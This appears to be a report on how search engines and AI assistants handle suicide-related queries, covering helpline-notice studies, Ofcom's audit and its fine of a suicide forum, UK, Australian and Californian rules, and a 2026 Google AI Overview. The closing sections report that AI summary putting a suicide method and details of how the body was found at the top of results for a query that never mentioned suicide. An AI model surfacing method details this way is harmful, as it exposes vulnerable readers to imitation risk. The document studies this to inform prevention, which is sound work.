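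The Lifeline told Google that legitimate calls had risen by 9 per cent since the launch. Google gave no exact period and no comparison, so the rise could have had other causes. *How search engines may help reduce drug-related suicides*, by Haim, Scherr and Arendt, treats the figure as showing that the notice increases calls. *Algorithms without frontiers?*, by the same three researchers, more accurately calls it anecdotal.

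### Ten months of Bing searches

Cheng and Yom-Tov tried to find out what people do after seeing a notice. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing. At the time, Google showed notices in all four regions they studied, while Bing showed them only in the United States and the United Kingdom. They counted an English search as suicide-related if it triggered Bing's notice in June 2017, and a Chinese search if it triggered Google's notice. The study therefore has no data on people whose suicide-related searches used wording that didn't trigger these notices.

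For each region, two coders independently sorted the 100 pages that Bing displayed most often for these queries (91 in Hong Kong), and they agreed on 87 to 95 per cent of pages. They counted a page as promoting suicide if it mainly encouraged or romanticised suicide, or if it gave detailed information about methods. Most of the pages people saw were prevention pages, except in Taiwan, where 15.0 per cent were prevention pages and 13.8 per cent promoted suicide.

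Cheng and Yom-Tov then fitted two statistical models. The click model, a logistic regression on about 20 million observations, estimates how each feature of a search or page changes the odds that someone clicks on the page. Before adjustment, pages that promoted suicide drew more than their share of clicks everywhere except the United Kingdom. After adjustment for rank and other features, prevention pages and pages that promoted suicide had almost the same odds of a click, about a third of those for neutral pages. This is consistent with the British interviews, in which hospital patients preferred sources they considered factual. But the paper's text and table disagree about whether people clicked more later in the day, so the direction of the other estimates is also somewhat uncertain.

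The hazard model estimates how each feature changes the rate at which users searched for suicide methods, or for prevention, within the next seven days. Only the share of prevention pages among the results predicted later prevention searches (hazard ratio 1.18, P = .002). The share runs from zero to one, so the rate would be 18 per cent higher if every result were a prevention page than if none were. Going from three prevention pages in ten to six would raise the rate by about 5 per cent.

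This modestly supports ranking prevention pages higher. A larger share of prevention pages in the results was also associated with slightly more searches for methods (hazard ratio 1.01), as was a larger share of every other type of page about suicide. Bing chose the results to suit the query, so both associations may partly reflect what the person was already looking for.

### Why the Bing study cannot show that notices have no effect

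Of the people who did not click the notice, 40.1 per cent searched for suicide again, compared with 38.6 per cent of those who did (P = .42). Everyone in this comparison had seen a notice, so it does not measure the effect of displaying one, although the abstract presents it that way. People who click may also differ from those who don't in how distressed they are or how willing they are to seek help.

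The paper does not give the number of people who clicked, but its test statistics imply about 750 out of 49,950. With so few, the true difference in repeat searches could be anything from a fall of 5 percentage points to a rise of 2. A fall of 5 points would mean that one in eight of those who would otherwise have searched again did not.

The paper reports no association between the notice and clicks, but its click model could not have detected one. Bing showed the notice to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who typed these queries, but not to people in Hong Kong and Taiwan, so no calculation can separate the effect of the notice from the differences between regions. The model's estimate for the notice was 9.3, with a standard error of 34 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −57 to 76, on a scale where 0.7 doubles the odds of a click. The estimates for Hong Kong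 and Taiwan have the same very large standard error, which is a typical sign that a model cannot separate two effects.

The hazard model has a related weakness. Compared with people who did not see a notice, those who did lived in different regions and mostly searched in a different language, but the paper does not list region among the model's variables. The model also included only people who were active on Bing for at least seven days in a row, so it would have excluded anyone who went into hospital or died that week.

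Cheng and Yom-Tov compared Google and Bing within the same region, which avoids the problem of differences between regions. They used logs from people who had agreed to share their searches through a browser toolbar. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, only Google showed helpline notices.

| Region | Later search | Bing, no notice | Google, notice | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Anything about suicide | 69.6% | 75.0% | .67 |
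| Hong Kong | Methods | 26.1% | 35.7% | .46 |
| Hong Kong | Prevention | 8.7% | 3.6% | .44 |
| Taiwan | Anything about suicide | 80.1% | 75.5% | .31 |
| Taiwan | Methods | 63.5% | 61.2% | .66 |
| Taiwan | Prevention | 0.0% | 0.5% | .36 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but the samples were small. The Hong Kong percentages and P values are consistent with 23 Bing users and 28 Google users, and the Taiwanese ones with about 350 people in total. Google and Bing also ranked different pages below the helpline notice.

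The most serious gap is that search logs do not record calls, and a person can phone the number in the notice without clicking anything. Fewer searches could also be a bad sign. Cheng and Yom-Tov found that the phrase "kill myself" in a first search predicted fewer later searches for methods (hazard ratio 0.52), and suggested that some of these people might already have harmed themselves. A simpler explanation may be that the model counted both the phrase and the word "kill", which has its own hazard ratio of 2.43. The combined hazard ratio would then be about 1.3, which would mean more later searches for methods.

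Helplines' own records would be a better measure. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (2026) used them to evaluate a Google notice shown for those searches. In all five countries studied, visits to helpline websites rose as soon as the new notice launched, by about one a day in Ireland and 58 a day in Germany. The German estimate had a standard error of 26, and marketing campaigns running at the same time may have affected the counts. A similar study of suicide notices could count calls and chats, and would be stronger if the notice launched in different regions at different times.

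### Who sees a notice

Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, ran automated searches from servers in 11 countries to measure how often Google's helpline notice appeared. For each search, a program opened a fresh browser, typed a query from a list and recorded whether the notice came up.

In English, the notice appeared for just over 90 per cent of searches about ways to die and about 55 per cent of searches for help with suicidal thoughts. In other languages, even the highest rates were less than half of these. The lower rate for people seeking help is consistent with Google's original decision to target immediate crises. This gap may do little harm if the search results are mostly prevention pages, but it means more people don't see the notice at the early stage, when they are most open to help.

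Scherr and colleagues repeated the work in 2021 with 1.6 million searches in 17 countries and 16 languages, and found that the gaps between countries had narrowed but not closed. English searches in the United States were still the most likely to bring up a notice, and Spanish searches there were less likely to. The notice did not seem to exist in Bahrain, South Africa or Sweden. Google had named Sweden in its 2010 announcement of several kinds of emergency notice, but had not promised every country all of them.

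Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues, in *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries*, compared Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in March 2021, using ten queries in English and Spanish. Helpline notices appeared for 16 of 30 English searches (53 per cent) and four of 30 Spanish ones (13 per cent). The rates were 55 per cent on Google, 35 per cent on Bing and 10 per cent on DuckDuckGo. These averages are a poor guide to everyday searching because they come from only 60 searches and six of the ten queries concerned particular methods.

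Searches about a particular method brought up a helpline notice less often than general ones, and on Bing and DuckDuckGo they also brought up more harmful pages. On Bing, 31 per cent of the results for these searches encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it. A query that expressed hopelessness without mentioning suicide never produced a notice on any of the three search engines in either language. Bing also suggested further searches. For general queries it suggested searches such as "help for depression", but for the specific queries and the hopeless one its suggestions could lead someone towards self-harm.

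Haim and colleagues ran 215,999 Google searches from four American states in late 2019 to test the effect of adding a word to a query.

| What the programs typed | Searches | Notice shown |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase about ways to die by suicide | 24,583 | 99.7% |
| The same phrase and an unrelated word | 24,403 | 52.4% |
| The same phrase and the name of a drug | 73,029 | 24.6% |
| Only the unrelated word or the drug | 93,984 | 0.0% |

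Google performed poorly, showing the notice in none to 91 per cent of searches, depending on the drug. Its system was evidently more complicated than looking for a listed phrase anywhere in the query, which would have made the extra word irrelevant, or requiring an exact match, which would have removed the notice every time. The British patients' searches also became more specific as they came closer to an attempt, so the people in most danger were among the least likely to see the helpline number.

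Celebrity names had a similar effect. Arendt, Haim and Scherr ran searches in four European countries for *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing*, and Scherr and colleagues report that adding a celebrity's name to the word "suicide" could stop the notice altogether. The singer query from earlier could therefore have brought up no crisis number in the weeks when imitation is most likely. In Looi (2023), *The man helping prevent suicide with Google adverts*, the psychologist Sandersan Onie says that when he searched for terms connected with an Australian location known for suicides, Google showed him a map instead of a helpline.

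Apart from Onie's anecdote, this evidence is at least five years old, and search engines may have fixed some of the faults. An assistant's designer can easily repeat the tests by taking queries that reliably trigger a notice, adding a drug, a place or a famous name, translating them, and checking whether the notice still appears. A language model should handle such changes much better than a list, because it can recognise the same meaning in different words.

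Arendt and Scherr, in *Optimizing Online Suicide Prevention*, proposed making notices easier to trigger at times of higher risk. They found that American searches for "poisoning" peaked on New Year's Day and on the Saturday after Thanksgiving. Food poisoning could explain both peaks, and Arendt and Scherr acknowledge that the word is ambiguous. An assistant can judge risk better from the conversation than from the date.

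### Advertisements for help

Advertisements can also put help on a results page, and outsiders can test them without access to a search engine's data. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023) reported two studies in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*. In the American one, an advertisement for the national helpline ran for 16 days in 2019. It appeared 16,505 times and drew 664 clicks and 101 calls, at about $14 a call. The study had no comparison group, so some of these people might have called anyway, using the number in Google's own notice. The researchers could not tell when that notice was on the screen.

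The second study, a randomised trial in Australia in March 2022, compared two websites. Everyone in the trial saw an advertisement, so there was no comparison group without one. Google randomly sent those who clicked to either a general website or one designed for their age group. Both offered relaxation exercises, stories from people who had been suicidal, and links to services. The advertisement appeared 120,881 times and drew 6,227 clicks. The researchers counted 1,419 of those clicks as leading to engagement, which could mean following a link to call a service or just staying on the site for more than two minutes.

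About 90 per cent of the appearances followed searches about loneliness, debt or other troubles that did not mention suicide. For these searches, 23.9 per cent of clicks through to the general site led to engagement, compared with 20.3 per cent for the age-specific sites. There was no clear difference for the other groups. Searches about particular methods led to only 223 appearances, four clicks and no engagement. Onie and colleagues present their work as evidence that advertisements promote help-seeking. It shows that some people will click on an offer of help, but not that more people got help than would have otherwise.

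Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, compared the March advertising campaign, which avoided words such as "suicidal", with one in August that used them. Among people whose searches showed distress but did not mention suicide, engagement per appearance fell from 1.12 to 0.59 per cent with the explicit wording. Among those whose searches were openly suicidal, it rose from 1.10 to 2.13 per cent. The increase is based on about 19 cases of engagement in August, and the researchers did not assign people at random, so the season could have affected both results. Still, it seems sensible for an assistant to name suicide plainly when the person has done so, and otherwise to start with the trouble they describe.

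Later work has concentrated on people who have never sought help. *Using Optimised Google Ads Campaign to Reach those Under the Radar* (Onie and Larsen, 2024) reports on an Indonesian pilot in which 85 per cent of those who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts took a step towards help, such as calling a hotline or opening a chat with a friend. The pilot had no control group, and people who opened a chat may not have gone on to say anything.

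A newer randomised trial has a more useful design. ANZCTR's *Identifying and Reaching Individuals who have not sought Help for Suicide* (2023), a trial registry entry, describes three groups in Australia and Indonesia. One group sees a message about common reasons for not seeking help, with buttons to call or chat. Another sees a general message with the same buttons, and the control group sees the general message without the buttons. Comparing the last two groups will show whether putting help within one click makes people more likely to use it. However, the trial measures only what people do on the site, and Onie (2025), in *To Meet Them Where They Are*, still lists linking such campaigns to population outcomes as future work.

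Clicks can also be a poor guide to how many people reach a service. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec's Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform* reports that 9 to 14 per cent of people who saw its advertisements about anxiety and depression clicked on them, but only 0.38 per cent of visits from that campaign led to a crisis chat, compared with 1.93 per cent for the campaign about suicide. On the Dutch national helpline's website, about 3,800 people a month complete a test for suicidal thoughts, and 70 per cent score above the threshold for severe ones. According to *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, fewer than 10 per cent of them go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Advisers with personal experience of suicidal thoughts told Onie's team that describing what happens on a call would help. A notice has little room for that, but an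 assistant could add a sentence or two.

### Can a notice do harm?

Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that notices do no harm, because people who saw one did not go on to view more harmful pages or search for more method information. But their study's weaknesses prevent it from ruling out either benefit or harm. Arendt and Scherr argue more cautiously that a false alarm is far less serious than a miss, which could result in a death, and Haim and colleagues call the downside of false alarms negligible. That is surely right for a student who sees a crisis number above some statistics. But a notice could still harm someone who does need help and finds the notice discouraging.

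*Impact of online mental health screening tools on help-seeking* (2020) gives some reason for concern. It followed the later searches of 126,060 people whom Bing had directed to a mental health questionnaire. People who used sites that referred them to in-person care went on to search for ways to end their lives at 1.7 times the rate of other users (P = .007).

This result doesn't show that the referral had an effect. Nobody assigned users to sites at random, so sites that refer people to in-person care may have attracted people who were more unwell. The researchers also examined five features of the sites and six kinds of later search. If they tested all 30 combinations and the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one result this strong by luck would be about one in five. Their abstract reports no similar finding for referrals to crisis services, which are closer to what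 a notice offers. They call for large randomised trials.

The correlation fits the British interviews, in which some people felt more hopeless after a website referred them to services they had already tried, while others welcomed the referrals. The interviews make it plausible that referrals harm some people, but they cannot show how common that harm is.

The benefit is also uncertain, though there are better reasons to expect one. Scherr and colleagues cite research by Gould and colleagues as showing that the Lifeline stopped 79.6 per cent of its clients from killing themselves. Gould and colleagues asked callers how they felt about their care, so the figure cannot be a count of deaths prevented. But callers' suicidal thoughts and hopelessness tended to fall during calls and in the weeks afterwards. Even if only a few people in every thousand who see a notice call the number, showing it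 barely inconveniences the others.

A search engine or assistant should therefore show the notice for a wide range of queries, in the user's language, and especially when a query becomes more specific. The notice is likely to be riskier when it replaces the answer than when it appears beside one, because replacing the answer leaves someone who distrusts helplines with nothing else. A notice can also make a page of results look safer than it is. Bing showed one for seven of the 20 searches that Borge and colleagues ran, while 22 per cent of its results encouraged suicide or discussed ways to do it. They think removing or demoting such pages would probably do more good than adding a helpline number above them. No study has compared the two measures, but a company can take both.

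## The British suicide forum and the duties of search engines

A helpline notice does not change the search results below it. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, commissioned an audit of how much harmful material those results contain. For the audit, published as *One Click Away* (2024), Jussim, Finkelstein and colleagues entered 30 search terms into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and AOL in March 2023. Ten terms concerned suicide, ten non-suicidal self-injury and ten eating disorders. The researchers ran web, image and video searches for each term on each engine, 450 searches in all, and collected up to 100 links per search, for a total of 37,647. They used a browser with no history and a connection that appeared to come from Manchester, and they turned the SafeSearch filter off for web searches.

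Two coders independently looked at each linked page for no more than a minute, and colleagues settled any disagreements. They judged that 22 per cent of the links celebrated, glorified or taught one of the three behaviours.

| Subject of the search | Links | Promoted the behaviour | Labelled "extreme" | Ambiguous | Prevention | First two coders agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-injury | 11,970 | 25% | 28 links | 12% | 17% | 79% |
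| Suicide | 13,054 | 12% | 27 links | 37% | 25% | 63% |
| Eating disorders | 12,623 | 29% | 254 links | 18% | 22% | 65% |

The figure for suicide was therefore about half the headline figure. The coders labeled pages "extreme" if they encouraged readers to harm themselves or gave instructions, and only 27 links from the suicide searches got that label. In one minute, the coders could have missed instructions further down a long page. They also put detailed personal accounts of recovery in the ambiguous group, which was very large for suicide. The other pages counted as promotion ranged from open praise to mere depiction. For example, a picture of scars with no message counted as promoting self-injury. Jussim and colleagues call their percentages approximations because the coders disagreed so often.

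Of the image results collected, 28 per cent were harmful, compared with 20 per cent of web results and 16 per cent of video results. Image searches produced half of all the harmful links, partly because they produced 39 per cent of all the links collected. The higher rate for images is another reason for an assistant not to add retrieved pictures to a written answer.

Assistants mostly build answers from the top few web results. In Google's web searches, 7 per cent of first results (about two of 30) promoted one of the behaviours, as did 20 per cent of the first five results. An assistant that used only the first result would usually have avoided such pages, but one that combined the first five would often have retrieved at least one.

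### What coded search terms do to the figure

People who share material about self-injury often use abbreviations and altered spellings to get past filters. The researchers surveyed these communities for their vocabulary and combined the coded terms they found with ordinary phrases. Coded terms accounted for 19 of the 22 percentage points, and ordinary phrases for the other three.

Jussim and colleagues conclude that users are six times more likely to encounter harmful content when they search with a coded term. They appear to have divided 19 by 3, which is correct only if both kinds of term returned the same number of links. In that case, 38 per cent of the links from coded terms were harmful, compared with 6 per cent from ordinary ones. If coded terms had returned two thirds of the links, the rates would be about 29 and 9 per cent, and the ratio about three.

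Either way, the 22 per cent depends on the mixture of terms. If coded terms and ordinary phrases returned equal numbers of links, an audit using only ordinary phrases would have reported 6 per cent. The researchers chose the coded terms because communities that promote self-injury use them, so the results are weak evidence of what a typical person's search returns. Cheng and Yom-Tov, who started from the pages that Bing displayed most often, found mainly prevention pages outside Taiwan.

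The audit is much better evidence of a weakness in search engines. Few reputable pages contain a coded term, so a search engine has few reputable results to show for it. Researchers call this a data void. An assistant can avoid this problem because it writes its own search query. If it understands the coded term, it can search in ordinary language for help with self-injury and reply without teaching the user more of the vocabulary.

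Filtering by site would not solve the problem, because three social media platforms hosted 59 per cent of the harmful links and also host much harmless material. Excluding a whole site is easier to justify when harmful content is its main purpose.

### The forum and Ofcom's investigation

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to protect users from illegal content, which includes posts that intentionally encourage or assist suicide. These duties came into force on 17 March 2025. Three weeks later, Ofcom opened its first investigation of a service under the Act. The service is a suicide forum run from the United States, which Ofcom has not named. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* (2025), the Act applies to a foreign site if people in the UK can use it and its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them.

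The provider repeatedly said that British rules did not apply to it, but on 1 July 2025 it introduced a geoblock, which turns away visitors with UK internet addresses. The page they saw promoted ways around the block until Ofcom objected and the provider removed the message. Ofcom decided to monitor the block and gave the case less priority. On 4 November, Samaritans sent Ofcom evidence that people in the UK could open a mirror site, a copy of the forum at a different address. The copy went offline within days, and Ofcom made the case a priority again.

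On 13 May 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined the forum's provider £950,000. The regulator had found guides and discussions of suicide methods on the forum, some of them years old, and the provider had pinned or reposted many of them itself. Registered members in the UK could also still log in despite the geoblock. Ofcom gave the provider ten working days to comply and prepared to ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

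The provider then closed the gap, so Ofcom could no longer seek the order. On 20 July, Ofcom (2026) announced that it had exhausted every legal route. A court can order a block only while a service is breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine is not enough. The Act also does not allow an order that would take effect automatically if the provider lifted the geoblock. Ofcom reported that major search engines had removed their links to the forum.

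Bereaved families were angry. In *The Online Safety Act is supposed to make Britain's internet a safe space* (2026), the journalist Adele Walton, whose sister Aimee died in 2022 after visiting the forum, writes that parents got past the geoblock within seconds during the meeting at which Ofcom told them the news. They used a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. The families want a public inquiry.

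Both published counts of deaths linked to the forum come from one charity, the Molly Rose Foundation. Ofcom credits the foundation for its figure of "over 130" UK deaths, which probably comes from a report, described by Computer Weekly, in which the foundation counted at least 133 deaths over five years. The foundation's response to the fine, *Ofcom fines online suicide forum £950,000 after campaign by survivors*, gives at least 164, and Walton uses the same number. The higher count seems to be an update. Both are counts of people connected with the forum, some of whom might have died without it, and there may be others whose use of it nobody discovered.

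In October, Ofcom's head of online safety wrote to a House of Lords committee about new powers that might help (Griffiths, 2026, *Online Safety Act*). Griffiths suggests letting courts block a site that has complied for now but could easily return, and extending orders to new mirror sites without a fresh hearing. Griffiths also proposes blocking services that do not pay their fines. By the time of the letter, Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act to 11 providers, worth over £7 million in total. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, about 2 per cent of the amount fined. The forum's provider had not paid by its June deadline.

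### Searching for the forum by name

In a separate dispute, the Molly Rose Foundation said Google's listing of the forum breached the Act. Google pointed to the allowance for navigational queries, which are searches for a particular site by name.

Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), a draft that includes amendments not yet in force, sets out how such an allowance works. A search service that finds illegal content can either remove it from the results or rank it lower. A service that chooses to rank the content lower need not place it below other results when the search is so specific that it is reasonably the most relevant result. A search for a site by name is an obvious example, though the passage does not mention site names.

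Ofcom responded to the dispute by explaining the "one click" duty. A search engine is responsible for what a user finds by clicking on a result, but not for what the user finds by clicking further within the site. Jussim and colleagues drew the same line in their audit, where coders never went beyond the first page. If a forum's front page contains no illegal content and the guides are two clicks away, a link to the front page may fall outside the duty while a link directly to a guide falls within it.

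The wording gives Google's position some support, but the allowance concerns only how low a result must rank and does not stop a company from removing the link. Under the same code, services are to consider how much illegal content a site holds, how severe the harm could be, and users' interest in any lawful material they would lose access to. The first two considerations weigh against a forum whose provider pins guides to suicide methods.

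The allowance can also be criticized on practical grounds, because it assumes that people who type a site's name have already chosen to visit it and that the search engine should take them there. The British interviews suggest that someone making such a specific search could be close to an attempt. The searcher could also be a reporter, or a mother who has found the name in her son's browsing history.

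An assistant can help all of these people without linking to the site. It can say that the site is a forum Ofcom fined over illegal suicide content, offer crisis contacts, and tell the mother how to ask her son directly whether he is thinking about suicide. The reporter can work from Ofcom's published decision. This is harder for a traditional search engine because it mainly responds to a site's name with a link to that site.

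### What British law requires of search services

Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material* (2025) summarises the duties, and the codes give the details. A company that follows the codes counts as complying with the Act. It can use other measures instead if it keeps a record of how they meet the duties and protect freedom of expression and privacy.

| Content or search | Whom the measure covers | What the service should do |
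|---|---|---|
| Illegal content, such as posts intended to encourage or assist suicide | All UK users | Remove it or rank it lower |
| Content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or gives instructions | Anyone the service has not established to be an adult | Blur images and rank other content lower |
| The same content, on large general search engines | Users the service has identified as children | Leave it out, with a filter they cannot switch off |
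| Searches about suicide or suicide methods, on large general search engines | All UK users | Show crisis information |
| Harmful search suggestions, on large general search engines | All UK users | Let people report them, and remove them where appropriate |

The test for illegal content depends on intent. A post written to help a stranger die is illegal, but a newspaper that describes a singer's suicide in too much detail has almost certainly not broken the law. Most of the material linked to imitation in the population studies is lawful. An assistant could therefore obey the rules on illegal content and still describe a suicide method in the first sentence of its answer.

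The rules for children also cover lawful material. According to *Ofcom fires warning shot to search engines on self-harm content*, the regulator planned to use the 2024 audit in its consultation on these rules, which took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for search services* (2025), in the version submitted to the government that April, applies blurring and lower ranking to everyone the service has no good reason to consider an adult, and a user's own statement of age is not enough. Many adults who have never proved their age should therefore receive the same protection. The children's code has the same allowance for very specific searches, so a harmful page may still come first. The service should leave the page out altogether only for users it has identified as children.

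Ofcom expects search engines to show crisis information for searches about suicide generally as well as about methods, and for children's searches about self-harm and eating disorders. This rule is better than Google's original one, but a company must still recognise these queries, even when they include a drug's name.

Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published draft amended Illegal Content Codes of Practice* reports that the June 2026 draft adds encouraging or assisting serious self-harm to the priority offences, the crimes that services must do most to prevent. Encouraging or assisting suicide was already a priority offence.

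### How the rules apply to AI answers

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a service that lets people search more than one website or database is a search service, whether or not it looks like a traditional search engine. The Online Safety Act therefore covers an assistant that searches the web. A chatbot falls outside the Act if it talks only to its user, does not search several sites or databases, and cannot produce pornography.

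This distinction suits search engines better than assistants, because the same assistant might search the web to answer one question about coping with suicidal thoughts and answer the next from its training. The search codes apply to "search content", which plainly includes retrieved pages. It is less clear how far they cover an answer written without a search, although the user may notice no difference. A company would be wise to apply one safety policy to both kinds of answer.

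An assistant that writes a single answer cannot move a harmful source down a list of results. Under the children's code, where the way a service presents its results makes blurring or lower ranking impossible, appropriate action includes removing the content. On a natural reading, an assistant should leave harmful material out of its answer for anyone who might be a child, rather than mention it further down. The illegal content code has no equivalent passage in its ranking rules, but it lists removal as one of two options, and removal is the only one that makes sense for a written answer.

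The government has begun to deal with chatbots that do not search. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that ministers can now amend the Online Safety Act to address illegal AI-generated content. This power did not by itself bring every chatbot under the Online Safety Act. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* also describes a new offence of making or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content.

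CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, doubts that widening the Act would be enough. It argues that the Act was designed to limit how platforms spread harmful content, whereas a chatbot can harm someone directly through conversation. This objection is persuasive when a chatbot gradually starts agreeing with a user's hopelessness, since there may be no illegal passage to remove. It is weaker for retrieval, because an assistant that finds a guide on a forum and summarises it is spreading that guide much as a search engine would, and probably in a more convenient form.

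### Australia and California

Australia also has a code specifically for search engines, which covers age-restricted material and took effect on 27 December 2025. It requires them to direct people who search for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders to sources of support, and to check the ages of logged-in users. As in Britain, the query triggers the duty to point to support. Britain's code goes further on illegal suicide content by also telling services to act on the search results.

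California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, regulates conversations instead. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, including by directing users to crisis services if they express such thoughts. They must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue.

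California's law excludes some products used only for purposes such as customer service, and it is uncertain whether a general search assistant counts as a companion. A person might use the same assistant to compare train fares and to talk about loneliness. California's law would matter more in the conversation about loneliness, whereas the British search codes apply when the assistant looks something up. Neither covers both uses well. The Californian reports will count referrals, which has the same weakness as counting clicks on a helpline notice.

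### Is removing links worthwhile?

Removing links to the forum can help people who do not know it exists. Someone who starts with a vague question and follows whatever links appear, as some of the young adults in the British interviews did, is less likely to reach the forum if it is missing from the results. The research on publishing suicide methods also suggests that even a short delay can matter in a crisis. Nobody has measured whether removing these links reduced deaths, and it would be hard to do so because the forum tightened its geoblock in the same period.

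The geoblock and the removal of links may both fail for people who use a VPN. Ofcom does not say which search engines removed the links, or whether they did so outside the UK. If they acted only in the UK, someone using a VPN could both find the forum and open it, because the search engine and the forum would each treat that person as a foreign visitor. The geoblock alone would keep out most people without a VPN, so removing links only in the UK would add rather little. Removing them everywhere would make the forum harder to find for VPN users and for people in other countries.

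British law cannot require that, since the Act covers only a service's effects on people in the UK. A company can still choose to do it, and an assistant's designer has little reason to make the filter depend on location, because instructions for suicide are no safer for readers outside the UK.

An assistant should not rely on a list of blocked addresses, because mirror sites can appear at new ones. Samaritans, not Ofcom, found the third copy of this forum, and a company that had blocked two addresses would have missed it. An assistant usually has the text of a page before it writes an answer, so it can compare that text with pages already on the list. This would also catch some guides copied to other sites. The assistant must still withhold method information when this check misses a page.

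News coverage can also lead people to the forum. An article that criticises the site may name it, and an assistant's summary could repeat the name to someone who had only asked about online safety law. Ofcom and Walton both discuss the forum without naming it, so an assistant can too.

The strongest objection to removing a suicide forum from search results is that its members may feel less alone there. A search engine that hid every discussion of suicidal feelings would cut many people off from support. This forum is a much easier case, because regulators found long-standing instructions that the provider itself had promoted. Moderated communities offer company without such instructions, and an assistant that declines to link to the forum can link to one of them instead.

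Whoever keeps the list of removed sites could still make mistakes or extend it too far. Ofcom's code recommends a way for people to complain and appeal, which would matter to a small support group whose site a classifier had wrongly flagged as harmful. Internet providers also have to decide what to block. Britain's net neutrality rules generally stop them from blocking lawful content, and Walton says that these rules conflicted with the need to block the forum. On the day it announced that its powers had run out, Ofcom wrote to the providers to confirm that its guidance does not prevent them from including suicide material in their content filters. A filter that broad could easily block prevention pages and coping stories as well, so readers would lose far more useful material than if one well-documented site were removed.

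## Google's AI summaries in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Google showed an AI summary that drew on ordinary news reports, which are unaffected by removing a forum from search results. On 30 June, Nicola Agius, who manages search traffic for the newspaper publisher Reach, saw an Instagram post saying that a television presenter's brother had died. She typed the presenter's name and "brother" into Google to check. *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the AI Overview at the top of the page said the brother had died by suicide. The overview also gave the place, the exact method and its physical effect, and had a separate section on how he was found.

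Two days later, the same search produced a similar summary. The first two paragraphs stated the method, and the first line behind the "show more" button repeated it in more detail.

Agius had not asked how he died or mentioned suicide in her query, so there was nothing in it for a self-harm classifier to flag. Ofcom's rule on showing crisis information probably would not have applied either, because it covers searches about suicide. Anyone who looked up the name out of curiosity could have seen the method without wanting to, much as newspaper readers do.

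### How the method reached the first line

Tobitt checked the newspaper pages that Google cited. Metro gave the provisional cause of death in its third paragraph. The Daily Star gave it directly under the headline, about as prominently as the summary did. Google cited the Times for the method, but by Thursday morning the Times article contained none of the details. The summary handled the details worse than some of its sources did, but at least one newspaper had already made the same mistake.

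A model summarising a death tends to open with how the person died, wherever the articles mention it, and combining several articles can make this worse. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026), a safety assessment by an American non-profit that rates technology for families, argues that a summary is most likely to keep the points that many sources repeat. If three newspapers each mention a method once, well down the page, a model may treat the detail as important because it is repeated. The assessment did not measure this effect, but its argument fits what happened in July.

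Summaries can also leave out uncertainty. The cause of death was provisional, and the full inquest was not due until October. Lois Sparkes, head of safeguarding at the British mental health charity Mind, told Tobitt that AI summaries make sensitive and uncertain matters look like fact. She also criticised some of the press coverage and said some summaries did little to direct people to support. She wants AI summaries of news to meet the same standards as traditional media. Tobitt's publication asked Google for comment, but the article contains no reply.

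The citation of the Times has two likely explanations. Google may have used a copy of the article from before an editor removed the details, as Tobitt suspects editors did at some newspapers. Or the model may have taken the method from another page and attached the wrong link. Common Sense Media warns that a link in an AI summary shows only that the system consulted the page, not that the page supports the sentence beside it.

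An assistant could avoid stale details by fetching each page again just before citing it and leaving out anything that has been removed. That would respect an editor's correction, but it would not have kept the method out of this summary, because the Daily Star and Metro still included it.

Google's *AI features and your website* lists tags that publishers can use to limit what Google shows from a page. One of them can cover a single passage, so an editor could tag the sentence that gives the method. But the method would still appear in the summary if one other newspaper left its own sentence untagged.

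A better safeguard would check the answer as well as the query. If a draft answer says that someone died by suicide, the system could remove the method and location and add a crisis line, whatever the person typed. This would work for a query like Agius's, which contained no sign of what the answer would include.

### When Google summarises the news

Google (2024) said that it aimed not to show AI Overviews for "hard news", where freshness and factual accuracy are important. It still shows them much less often for major headlines than for most other subjects. According to figures from the analytics company Newzdash, reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026), AI Overviews appeared in March for 5 per cent of queries about breaking news and major headlines, 24 per cent of entertainment queries and 61 per cent of health queries.

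If Google's systems treat a death in a presenter's family as entertainment, limiting summaries for hard news will not prevent many like the one in July. That gap would be especially concerning because research on imitation finds that suicides rise most after the deaths of entertainers. The limits on hard news may also be weakening. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) reported that summaries were appearing above the box of news stories, though its evidence was a handful of searches.

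Later in July, Google began placing publishers' stories inside some summaries. Press Gazette, the trade publication Tobitt writes for, reports that this happened most often for entertainment, 35 per cent of the time in the United States and 32 per cent in the United Kingdom. These links may help a little, because a careful editor keeps the suicide method out of the headline, but the model can still include it in the summary.

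One badly written AI Overview can reach a very large audience. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, more than 2.5 billion people use AI Overviews each month. A newspaper that names a suicide method in its headline affects its own readers, whereas an AI Overview appears in search results above the links to every newspaper.

### A test with children's accounts

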